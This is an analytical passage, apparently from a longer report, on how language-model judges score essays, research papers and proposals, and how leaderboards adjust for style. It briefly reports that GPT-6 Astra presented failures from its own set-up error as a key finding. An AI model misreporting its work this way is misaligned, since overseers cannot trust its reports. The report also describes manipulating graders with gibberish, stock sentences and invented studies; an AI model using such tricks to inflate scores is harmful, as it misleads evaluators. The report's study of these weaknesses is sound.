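The models' essays probably were better to some extent, and a fair marker should prefer a clear, well-supported essay to a muddled one. The student average rose from 42.50 in elementary school to 53.83 in middle school and 64.00 in high school, while the models averaged 67.25, 75.50 and 72.63. The gap therefore shrank from 24.75 points in elementary school to 8.63 in high school. Much of the overall gap seems to come from comparing children with models that write like adults whatever age they are told to imitate, although each student average is based on only two essays.

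An experiment could test how much of the models' lead over the students is due to polish rather than better essays. An editor would correct the spelling and register of the student essays without changing the arguments, and new readers who didn't know that machines had written any of the essays would score them all. If the corrections raised only the marks for spelling and register, and raised them to the models' level, the models would still lead by about 10 points. If the marks for evidence also rose, even though the evidence was the same, polish must have influenced how readers saw the argument. In a reverse test, the editor would replace the concrete evidence in the machine essays with fluent generalities to see whether the marks for evidence fell.

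Researchers call it a halo effect when a general impression affects scores on separate criteria like this. Language models show it too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 2,377 student essays and found no credible evidence that their halo effect was larger than that of trained people. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt halved the LLM judges' halo effect.

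Walsh and Ivan ran the kind of experiment needed on the Korean essays, but on an LLM-based scoring system (*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, 2026). They work for Acuity Insights, the company behind the system, and designed it to ignore writing quality. Students described in about 54 words how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two friends who lead a group project. The researchers altered 545 of these answers in various ways and had the system score them again from 1 to 5.

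| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 |
| Sentences restating the situation added | 3.12 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 |
| One stock sentence added | 3.28 |

Padding didn't raise scores, and the system could handle spelling so bad that a person could hardly read it. The only addition that raised scores was a generic sentence that would fit almost any conflict in the test, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." The gain was small and arguably deserved, since respect is one of the things the test is supposed to measure. The answers were very short, but the results suggest that developers can build an LLM scorer that largely ignores surface errors if they set out to.

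In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays, and a GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the other one 26. The same grader gave 764 student essays an average of 18.2 points, while human graders gave them an average of 13.95. One human grader gave full marks to seven student essays and the other to two, with no essay in common. GPT-4.1's essays may have been excellent, but the GPT-based grader already scored student essays more than four points higher than people did, and a preference for GPT-written text could have raised its marks further.

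### Nonsense essays and the software that marked them

Essay-scoring software is much older than language models. Early programs calculated features of the text, such as the variety of its vocabulary, and combined them into a score. For one program, researchers chose features that tend to appear in good writing, but a text can have those features and still make no sense.

Defenders of essay-scoring software had argued that an expert writer could fool it but a student couldn't. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, explains in *BABEL Generator* that the response was to try fooling it with something less intelligent than any student, another computer. He and three collaborators wrote a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical gibberish, such as "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent."

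The testing organization ETS used a program called e-rater to score essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Perelman showed in 2014 that e-rater consistently gave gibberish essays from the BABEL generator 5 or 6 out of 6. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* notes that ETS researchers later reported a way to flag the generator's essays. That stops one kind of gibberish but doesn't make the features e-rater measures a better test of whether an essay makes sense.

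Human raters also gave lower scores than e-rater to essays that made sense. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), they gave 38.5% of GPT-4o's essays a 4 out of 6, while e-rater gave none of them that score. So experienced human markers don't always favor machine prose as much as software does. This is especially relevant because automated scoring is in official use. New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA (2026), used it in a writing assessment that year and sent some scripts to human markers.

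There appears to be no published test of a current LLM grader on Perelman's nonsense essays. For *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, the writer asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate some of the old gibberish. Its reply noted that the meaning was unclear and that many words didn't fit together, problems e-rater had not identified. But the reply also credited one passage with "strong philosophical ambition", and it never concluded that the text was meaningless.

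Similar nonsense has scored well for style. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short texts for literary quality. He started with a text about a man walking down a rainy street and made the wording increasingly far-fetched. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models gave high ratings even to phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". A grader looking for an argument might react differently. In the same article, the philosopher Henry Shevlin doubted that people are so different from the models.

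Wondering About AI's *I ran over 1,000 API calls* describes an informal experiment that comes closer to school marking. A parent had four OpenAI models grade a mediocre essay, then a version with added words like "ergo", phrases from the rubric and an invented Stanford study. Three of the models gave the altered version 10 out of 10. The fourth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, was less affected but still added more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric lowered the original's score from 8.40 to 6.15 and widened the gap between the two versions from 1.60 to 3.85 points. The experiment used a single essay, graded 20 times by each model, so the numbers may not hold for others.

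Current graders are better than the old software at detecting repetition. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, pasting in an answer twice lowered its score, whereas the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier neural system.

### How far expert readers agree

Professional readers also disagree a good deal, though the three Korean readers may have disagreed about creativity because they were undergraduates. In *EssayBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), 14 professional annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics compared Chinese essays by seven language models. Three annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie. All three agreed on 58.1% of pairs, and at least two agreed on 95%.

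At least two of the three readers agreed on 95% of pairs, which is less impressive than it sounds because three people choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would do so on 78%. All three readers agreed on 58.1% of pairs, well above the 11% expected by chance, but at least one dissented on about two pairs in five.

Yet research on school exams often finds that examiners rank essays very consistently, with reliabilities above 0.80 or even 0.90. Both findings can be right, since these reliabilities describe the combined judgement of many people. If *r* is the reliability of one reader's scores, and the readers' disagreements are random, the average of *k* readers has

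reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the Korean totals, *r* is 0.605, so the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.82. For creative content, *r* is 0.185, and the reliability for three readers is only 0.41. Reaching 0.80 would take about 18 readers for creative content and 40 for natural phrasing. Experts' average scores can therefore rank essays consistently even when any two experts often disagree.

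However, a steady average isn't always meaningful. Readers 2 and 3 seem to have used different standards when scoring GPT-4o's essays on natural phrasing. Their scores of 0 and 5 average to 2.5, which reflects neither reader's judgment.

The spread in quality also matters, as in Zhu's simulations. The Korean essays ranged from elementary school children's work to fluent machine-written prose, and such a wide range helps readers agree on total scores. *EssayBench* annotators, by contrast, often had to choose between two competent answers to the same prompt.

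Readers may also agree on a quality that a rubric fails to describe. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested about 1,200 concepts for judging texts. One language model labeled texts according to a concept, and another tried to work out the concept from the labels. The second model did badly on some concepts, such as "comic voice", and larger models seemed unlikely to do much better. People still agreed moderately to highly on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. A yes-or-no rubric item about creativity might therefore miss some agreement that readers would show if they could judge in another way.

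### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement is the form of pairwise comparison used in schools. Examiners look at pairs of essays and choose the better one in each pair, without giving marks. Each essay appears in many pairs with different examiners, and a model like Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one by one.

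In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had fifteen examiners judge pairs of essays drawn from 150 written for GCSE English Language, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. Each examiner judged 100 pairs and was told to trust their instinct. The researchers dropped one examiner whose choices fitted poorly with the rest. To see whether the results meant anything beyond this one essay, they correlated the results with the same students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

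| Judgements per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| About 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The ordinary exam mark, given by one examiner using a detailed mark scheme, correlated at 0.64 with the other essay. Comparative judgement exceeded this correlation with six judgements per essay, but much of the benefit comes from having several readers. The examiners also tried a simplified marking method, giving each essay only a broad level for content and another for accuracy. Three such marks per essay produced a correlation of 0.71, the same as ten comparative judgements.

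The correlation with another essay can't show that the examiners ignored how smoothly the students wrote. A student who writes smooth sentences in one exam probably does so in the next, so rewarding smoothness would raise the correlation. Telling examiners to go with their gut reaction might even make them reward it more, though the study didn't test this.

With LLM judges, comparing essays also cancels out general harshness, because a judge that takes 200 points off every essay still picks the same winner. It doesn't cancel out a preference for polish. Harshness can vary widely between judges. On a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the twelve judges in the study by Sunkavalli had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most generous differed by 219 points on average. Changing to another version from the same developer moved scores by up to 133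 points.

The largest trials come from No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools. In its early test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds, and reversing the order of the stories changed 23% of its choices. Teachers have almost no such bias, choosing the essay on the left in 51% of over 37 million decisions. Claude also changed 75% of its original decisions when the prompt included invented experts who favored the weaker story.

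Later results were much better. Schools Week reported a No More Marking trial with 5,251 students aged 11 and 12, in which AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, also from No More Marking, reports 83% agreement across 133,983 decisions in a larger assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing. The company sells the system and these are its own figures, but the sample is very large and the agreement is close to that between teachers.

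No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that models made large, inexplicable errors when they marked essays one at a time, and did much better when they compared pairs. The company also attributes the improvement to cheaper models, which let it have each piece judged many times and filter out erratic choices.

In the large assessment's biggest disagreement between the AI judge and a teacher, the AI was probably less superficial. One of the two essays was good, but its handwriting was hard to read, and the teacher chose the other. The AI read a typed transcription and chose the good essay.

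Transcription can also cause errors. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) explains that the AI sometimes improves a student's writing while transcribing it, adding sense that the original lacks. The company has a system for catching these changes so that the judge doesn't compare sentences the student never wrote.

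## Research papers, proposals and reports

Researchers can test how much a judge rewards wording by having a model improve a writer's wording. *LLM-REVal*, a simulation of peer review from October 2025, includes such a test on research papers, where specialists can examine the methods and results as well as the prose.

The researchers collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference, ten on each of ten topics. They gave the papers' keywords to two DeepSeek models, which produced 100 papers on the same subjects in the conference's format. Running experiments would have taken too long, so the models predicted the results instead and wrote them up as findings.

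DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all 200 papers, playing the roles of three reviewers, the authors and a chair. The reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, the authors replied, and the chair summed up. The final score is the average of seven ratings, and a paper needed a 6 to be accepted.

| | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Won the comparison with its counterpart | 26% | 66% |

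A gap of less than 0.3 points made a big difference to acceptance, presumably because many scores were close to 6. Self-preference in the narrow sense can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also scored the machine papers higher on three of the topics, by 0.18 and 0.35 points.

Like the invented overhead shot in the *Citizen Kane* answer, the predicted results look like evidence, and a judge who has only the paper can't check them. Predictions can also be tidier than real data, so the judge may have rewarded findings that looked stronger rather than better prose.

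To see whether people agreed with the judge, the researchers picked the 15 pairs in which it favored the machine paper by the widest margin. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, including three co-authors, compared the papers without knowing who had written them. Two of them judged each pair. Of the 30 verdicts, 17 favored the human paper, 10 favored the machine paper, and three were ties.

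If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that they favor human papers. It does suggest they don't share the judge's clear preference on these pairs. But the judge was more likely to be wrong about these pairs than about typical ones, because the researchers had chosen those with its most lopsided scores. They had also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide who wrote them, which may have made those papers look worse.

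### Polishing papers without changing their content

In the polishing test, a model rephrased human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain almost as large as the score gap between human and machine papers.

The polished papers started at an average of 5.69, below the 5.94 for all the human papers, so they may have been a weaker group. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when they are scored again, even if nobody changes them. This could account for part of the gain, but it wouldn't explain why scores increased with the share of the text the model had polished.

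The researchers also measured how the language of human and machine papers differed, and how each feature correlated with the judge's scores over all 200 papers:

| Feature | Human papers | Machine papers | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper length | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Sentence length | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 26% | 43% | +0.28 |
| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 71% | 82% | +0.24 |
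| Reading difficulty (Flesch–Kincaid grade) | 11.5 | 13.3 | +0.19 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 4.2 | 5.3 | +0.20 |
| Ratio of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

Polishing moved the human papers towards the machine papers on these features, except the last two, which concern sentence structure. *LLM-REVal* concludes that the judge is biased towards this style. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because they pool human and machine papers. The machine papers scored higher and had more varied vocabulary, so variety would correlate with high scores even if it had no effect on the judge's scoring. Shorter papers also tend to repeat words less, so length and variety are related. The polishing test is better evidence because it changed the wording within a paper, but it changed many features at once.

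The polish may have made the papers clearer, in which case they deserved at least some of the gain. The measurements don't show whether it did. The machine papers have shorter sentences, which are usually easier to read, but their Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, is almost two years higher. This must come from longer words. *LLM-REVal* reports no human ratings of the polished papers and no check that the rewriting preserved their meaning. If the model changed "may improve" to "improves", for instance, the stronger claim could also have contributed to the gain.

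The test also lacked a second rewrite back into the original style to control for side effects. The result suggests that fluency can raise a score, but it provides little evidence about whether judges prefer generic prose, because a polished paper can keep every specific claim it had.

Some of the judge's higher scores reflected real improvements. A model used the judge's reviews to revise 22 machine-written papers that the judge had rejected, and their average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Two co-authors checked the revisions and agreed that they had improved 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address. But some of the rise would probably have happened without any revision, because the papers were selected for their low scores from the judge. Three other models that hadn't selected the papers scored the revisions only 0.10, 0.19 and 0.00 points higher than the originals.

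The judge may also give lower scores to critical writing. Human papers with more words such as "risk", "bias" and "failure" in their abstracts tended to score lower. Machine papers with more of these words tended to score higher, but they framed such topics more positively. The word list is crude, since it also contains technical terms such as "sparsity". About 5% of the human papers remained below the threshold after five rounds of revision, and *LLM-REVal* treats them as valuable work that the judge undervalued. However, conference reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and accepted only one. If the bias is real and extends to writing about film, it would lower the score of an essay arguing that a celebrated scene doesn't work.

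### Proposals rated by specialists

A judge's taste for polish matters less when both texts come from the same writer. That is the case in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from August 2026 that tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals specialists prefer. The proposals concern AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Baig and colleagues made the labels as follows:

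1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and polished 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated the proposals from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Four of them rated the proposals for each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
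4. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.
5. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which cut the benchmark from 166 pairs to 92.

The researchers' rating instructions were to focus on the concepts and not "just pick out LLM sounding text". Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues from the other discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, but only 42% for those held with medium confidence. The final labels match other researchers' scores 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human accuracy. So the benchmark consists of the clearest cases, and specialists still disagree on many of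 them.

An analysis of the discussions found that disagreements most often came from different expectations about how a technique would work (23%) and different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty (21%). In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that the models had also worked with few resources. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, acknowledges that such disagreement makes it unclear what the right answer is.

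Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the labels 60% of the time. Kimi K3 reached 59% and Grok 4.5 reached 58%, while most of the others were close to 50%. The newer models weren't clearly better than the older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56%, and Claude Opus 5, the newest, scored 51%.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A judge who guesses on 92 pairs has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. Scores between about 40% and 60% are therefore consistent with guessing, and Fable 5's score is at the upper edge of that range. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them reached 60%.

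Fable 5 probably has some real ability, though. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

The same arithmetic applies to scores below 50%. A model that scored 45% could just be guessing, but one that scored 35% would be favouring the proposals that specialists rated lower. That would be a more serious fault than guessing, because training another model on its verdicts would push that model towards worse proposals.

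The human figure is uncertain too. It rests on 85 of the pairs, which would give a margin of about 9 points either way if the pairs were independent, but they draw on only 50 proposals, and four of those appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs that include none of those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

The labels also depend heavily on two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. On 16 pairs, most of the held-out scores favored the proposal that the label didn't, so a judge with excellent but different taste would lose points on those pairs.

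Even the wording of the task changed the results. In the main test, the models predicted a particular researcher's scores. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, above Fable 5's best result in the main test. Since a change in wording can shift results this much, the exact order of the models means very little.

Five models also judged which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the specialists' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated more with the specialists' labels (0.36 to 0.51) than with their own choices (−0.22 to +0.12). The models could apparently recognise a newer idea but gave novelty little weight when choosing. Similarly, the judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed about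 which answer was more specific but not about how much specificity should count.

A writer can make a proposal sound important by naming a big problem, while novelty depends more on the particular idea. So the models could have been choosing grand but generic proposals. But Baig and colleagues didn't measure how generic the proposals were, and a model could also overrate the importance of a very specific one.

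The models also paid too much attention to the research question, although the instructions said that all the proposals answered their questions well enough and that judges should concentrate on the ideas. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. That is only about three more correct pairs per model, but it fits the reasons the models gave, which were often about how well a proposal answered the question.

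Baig and colleagues also ran an informal trial with real stakes in December 2025. They chose two of 40 machine-written proposals, made minor style edits, and entered them in a selection round alongside proposals by professional researchers. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

The last-placed proposal reads smoothly and names the benchmarks and models it would use. But it plans to test a wide range of prompt formats to see which make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, and it defines success as "several interventions with meaningful faithfulness improvement". A selection panel might well find that too general. The trial included only two proposals, so it can't show why the panel ranked them as it did, but fluent prose wasn't enough to keep this one from placing last.

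### Reports graded by hand

Judging a proposal means predicting whether the research will be worthwhile. A finished report is closer to a film analysis, because its writer has to work out what matters in the material and support that judgment with details a reader can check. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on such work using its own tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

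Epoch scores each model output by the share of rubric items it meets, using the items it would use for a human employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round. They caution that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met mostly the easier items. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

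Judges can miss mistakes in a report if they don't have access to the underlying work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge who read only the report might have taken this for a specific and surprising observation, and would have had to check the set-up to see that it came from a mistake.

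*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round, held in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

The 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is striking because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But the index doesn't score prose, so the gap alone doesn't show that the index overrates GPT-6.2 Astra's fluent but thin writing, or that any judge favors fluency.

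Two models with similar totals on the index can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the scores of the previous pair. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in maths, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's tasks also require skills that neither figure measures, such as learning a house style from examples. To find out whether fluency misleads a judge, Epoch would have to give the same reports to an LLM judge and see whether it scored GPT-6.2 Astra closer to Fable 5.2 than the human graders did.

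Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standards. This may be self-preference, or the models may have failed to recognize the better work. In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model that struggles to pick out key findings when it writes a report will probably also struggle to do so when it compares two reports. Roytburg and colleagues' control could separate these explanations by replacing the judge's own report with an equally weak one by another model.

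## Effects on public rankings of models

Public rankings of AI models, or leaderboards, combine thousands of judgements into a single order. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count, and the site turns them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Because voters write their own requests, someone who asks for an essay about a film may well have seen it, but nothing requires them to check the essay against the film.

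The top models' scores are close together. In the creative writing ranking that Arena (2026) published on November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 came first of 425 models with 1,525 points and Gemini 3 Pro came 14th with 1,484. A gap of 41 points means people would prefer the leader in only about 56% of comparisons between the two. Even a modest bonus for style could therefore move a model by a dozen places.

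### Adding style to the formula

To estimate such a bonus, researchers add style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If we replace each model's strength with its natural logarithm, the ordinary formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(strength gap)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. The adjusted formula is

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(strength gap + weight × style gap)

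The style gap is how much more of a feature, such as length, model *i*'s answer has than the opposing answer. The weight is how strongly that feature correlates with winning.

Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of comparisons, a lead of 0.20 in log-odds. A's answers are typically one unit longer, and the weight for length is 0.30, so length contributes 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. Adjusting for length changes A's lead to 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. On the Elo scale used in chess, A goes from 35 points ahead to 17 points behind.

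A program estimates the weight and all the strengths together from the votes. It can do so because the length of a model's answers varies from one request to the next. With the numbers above, A's results against B should look like this:

| How much longer A's answer is | A's expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| Same length | 47.5% |
| 1 unit | 55.0% |
| 2 units | 62.2% |

If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer than B's, the votes between them couldn't show whether A won through length or through better writing. The program would have to estimate the weight given to length from comparisons between other models.

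### The models that rose and fell

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with answers from a fixed GPT-4 model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected the verdicts on 258 models. The answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, and those it rejected averaged 239. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones averaged 160.

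Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what an LLM judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena didn't adjust its human votes for length at the time, so the improvement suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than people did.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published a version of its ranking that controlled for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. In this version, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

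The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, measures each feature relative to the size of the answers:

style gap = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The length gap between answers of 520 and 500 tokens is 0.02, whereas the gap between answers of 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The program then rescales the features to make their weights comparable. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for list items, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold phrases. A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer gets a bonus of about 43 points, slightly more than the difference between first and 14th place in the 2026 creative writing ranking.

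Like length and layout, tone was associated with winning. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, added emoji and tone to the features it adjusted for, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

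The Llama result matters because Meta had prepared that version to win votes. In April 2025, the Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the ordinary version to the ranking and changed their rules. In an unadjusted example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the customized version placed ninth. The ordinary version was 237th in creative writing in November 2026, though much of that difference must come from the many stronger models released since.

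According to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Arena has shown its ranking with style control by default since May 2025. It publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records one exception. In August 2025, the operators found that style had different effects on answers with web search, so they made the unadjusted search ranking the default while they investigated. In May 2026, they added corrections for two other biases in votes from a new type of comparison, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model was used earlier in the conversation.

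The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for length, formatting and how long the answer takes to load.

### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on answers in French by 116 models. They could measure the exact text each voter had seen because the data show when in the conversation each person voted.

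The weight given to bold text depends heavily on which other features are in the formula. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold text was the only feature. This fell to 19% when the researchers added headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also added length and measures of language. Long answers tend to have more of all these features, so the formula divides the credit among them.

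With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The changes on Compar:IA's live ranking, which uses its own adjustment, can be even larger. These were some of its ranks on July 27, 2026:

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
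| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Someone who already believes GPT-5.3 is the best of these models will find the adjusted order more convincing. But the adjustment also leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro below two lighter Gemini models, which is harder to believe.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 without adjustment, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for everything. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but every difference could be due to chance.

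So there is no evidence here that style control brings the ranking closer to the models' ability. But these benchmarks mostly test science, maths, code and reasoning, and the best model at those may not be the best writer. The ranking could have become better at predicting essay quality even if it became worse at predicting maths scores.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. People who read more may be less impressed by layout. But users decide whether to continue, so the people and requests in the two groups probably differ in other ways.

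### When style control removes quality

A longer answer may be better because it says more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. Suppose that model A in the worked example writes longer film essays because it discusses more of the film, and that people vote for it because of this. The votes would be the same as before, so the program would again give length a weight of 0.30 and place A below B, even though A deserved its lead.

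Votes alone don't show whether extra length is padding or useful content. The tests with padded answers could separate the two, and in those tests LLM judges differed widely in their preference for length.

*RSI Arena* shows this effect at the top of a ranking. In September and October 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Without style control, NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 points and the best agent-trained model, which GPT-6 Astra trained, scored 1,161. With style control, they were level at 1,094 and 1,095.

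The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last, even after the adjustment. Its median answer was 61 tokens long. After its agent received the votes and trained it further, the median grew to 508 tokens, and its deficit to NVIDIA's version on the adjusted scale shrank from 207 points to 35. If the adjustment had removed the whole effect of length, longer answers alone couldn't have produced this gain. The new answers may have been more useful, or the adjustment may have underestimated how much people like longer answers.

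In the second round, NVIDIA's version and the Astra-trained model were again roughly level with style control. But in 65 additional direct comparisons, NVIDIA's version won 39 and the Astra-trained model won 18. The unadjusted result is the better guide to which chatbot people will prefer. The adjusted result estimates which they would prefer if the answers had the same length and layout, which is not necessarily a better question.

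### What word counts miss

Style control does very little to correct for generic prose. The two invented answers about *Citizen Kane* have no headings, lists or bold text. The generic masterclass answer has 85 words and the specific six-breakfasts answer has 94, so the style gap for length is 9/179, or 0.05. If voters chose the masterclass answer for its polish, the adjusted ranking would count almost the whole win as model strength. It would slightly discount a win that the six-breakfasts answer earned for its observations, because that answer is longer.

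Measuring vocabulary doesn't separate fluent prose from specific analysis either. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning. Only the result for bold text was more stable. They caution that the measure may partly reflect specific subject matter, because names and technical terms also make vocabulary more varied. The figure was still 13.3% when they left out capitalized words.

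If varied vocabulary does reflect specific detail, controlling for it would take away credit that specific answers deserve. But generic prose can be varied too, and a film critic who follows one detail through a scene has to repeat its name. About 78% of the words in the generic masterclass answer are distinct, compared with 69% in the six-breakfasts answer, which keeps returning to the camera, the pan and the breakfasts.

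To adjust a ranking for generic prose, researchers would need to measure it directly, for example by checking each answer's specific claims against the film it discusses and counting those that are true.

### Format bias in benchmarks and reward models

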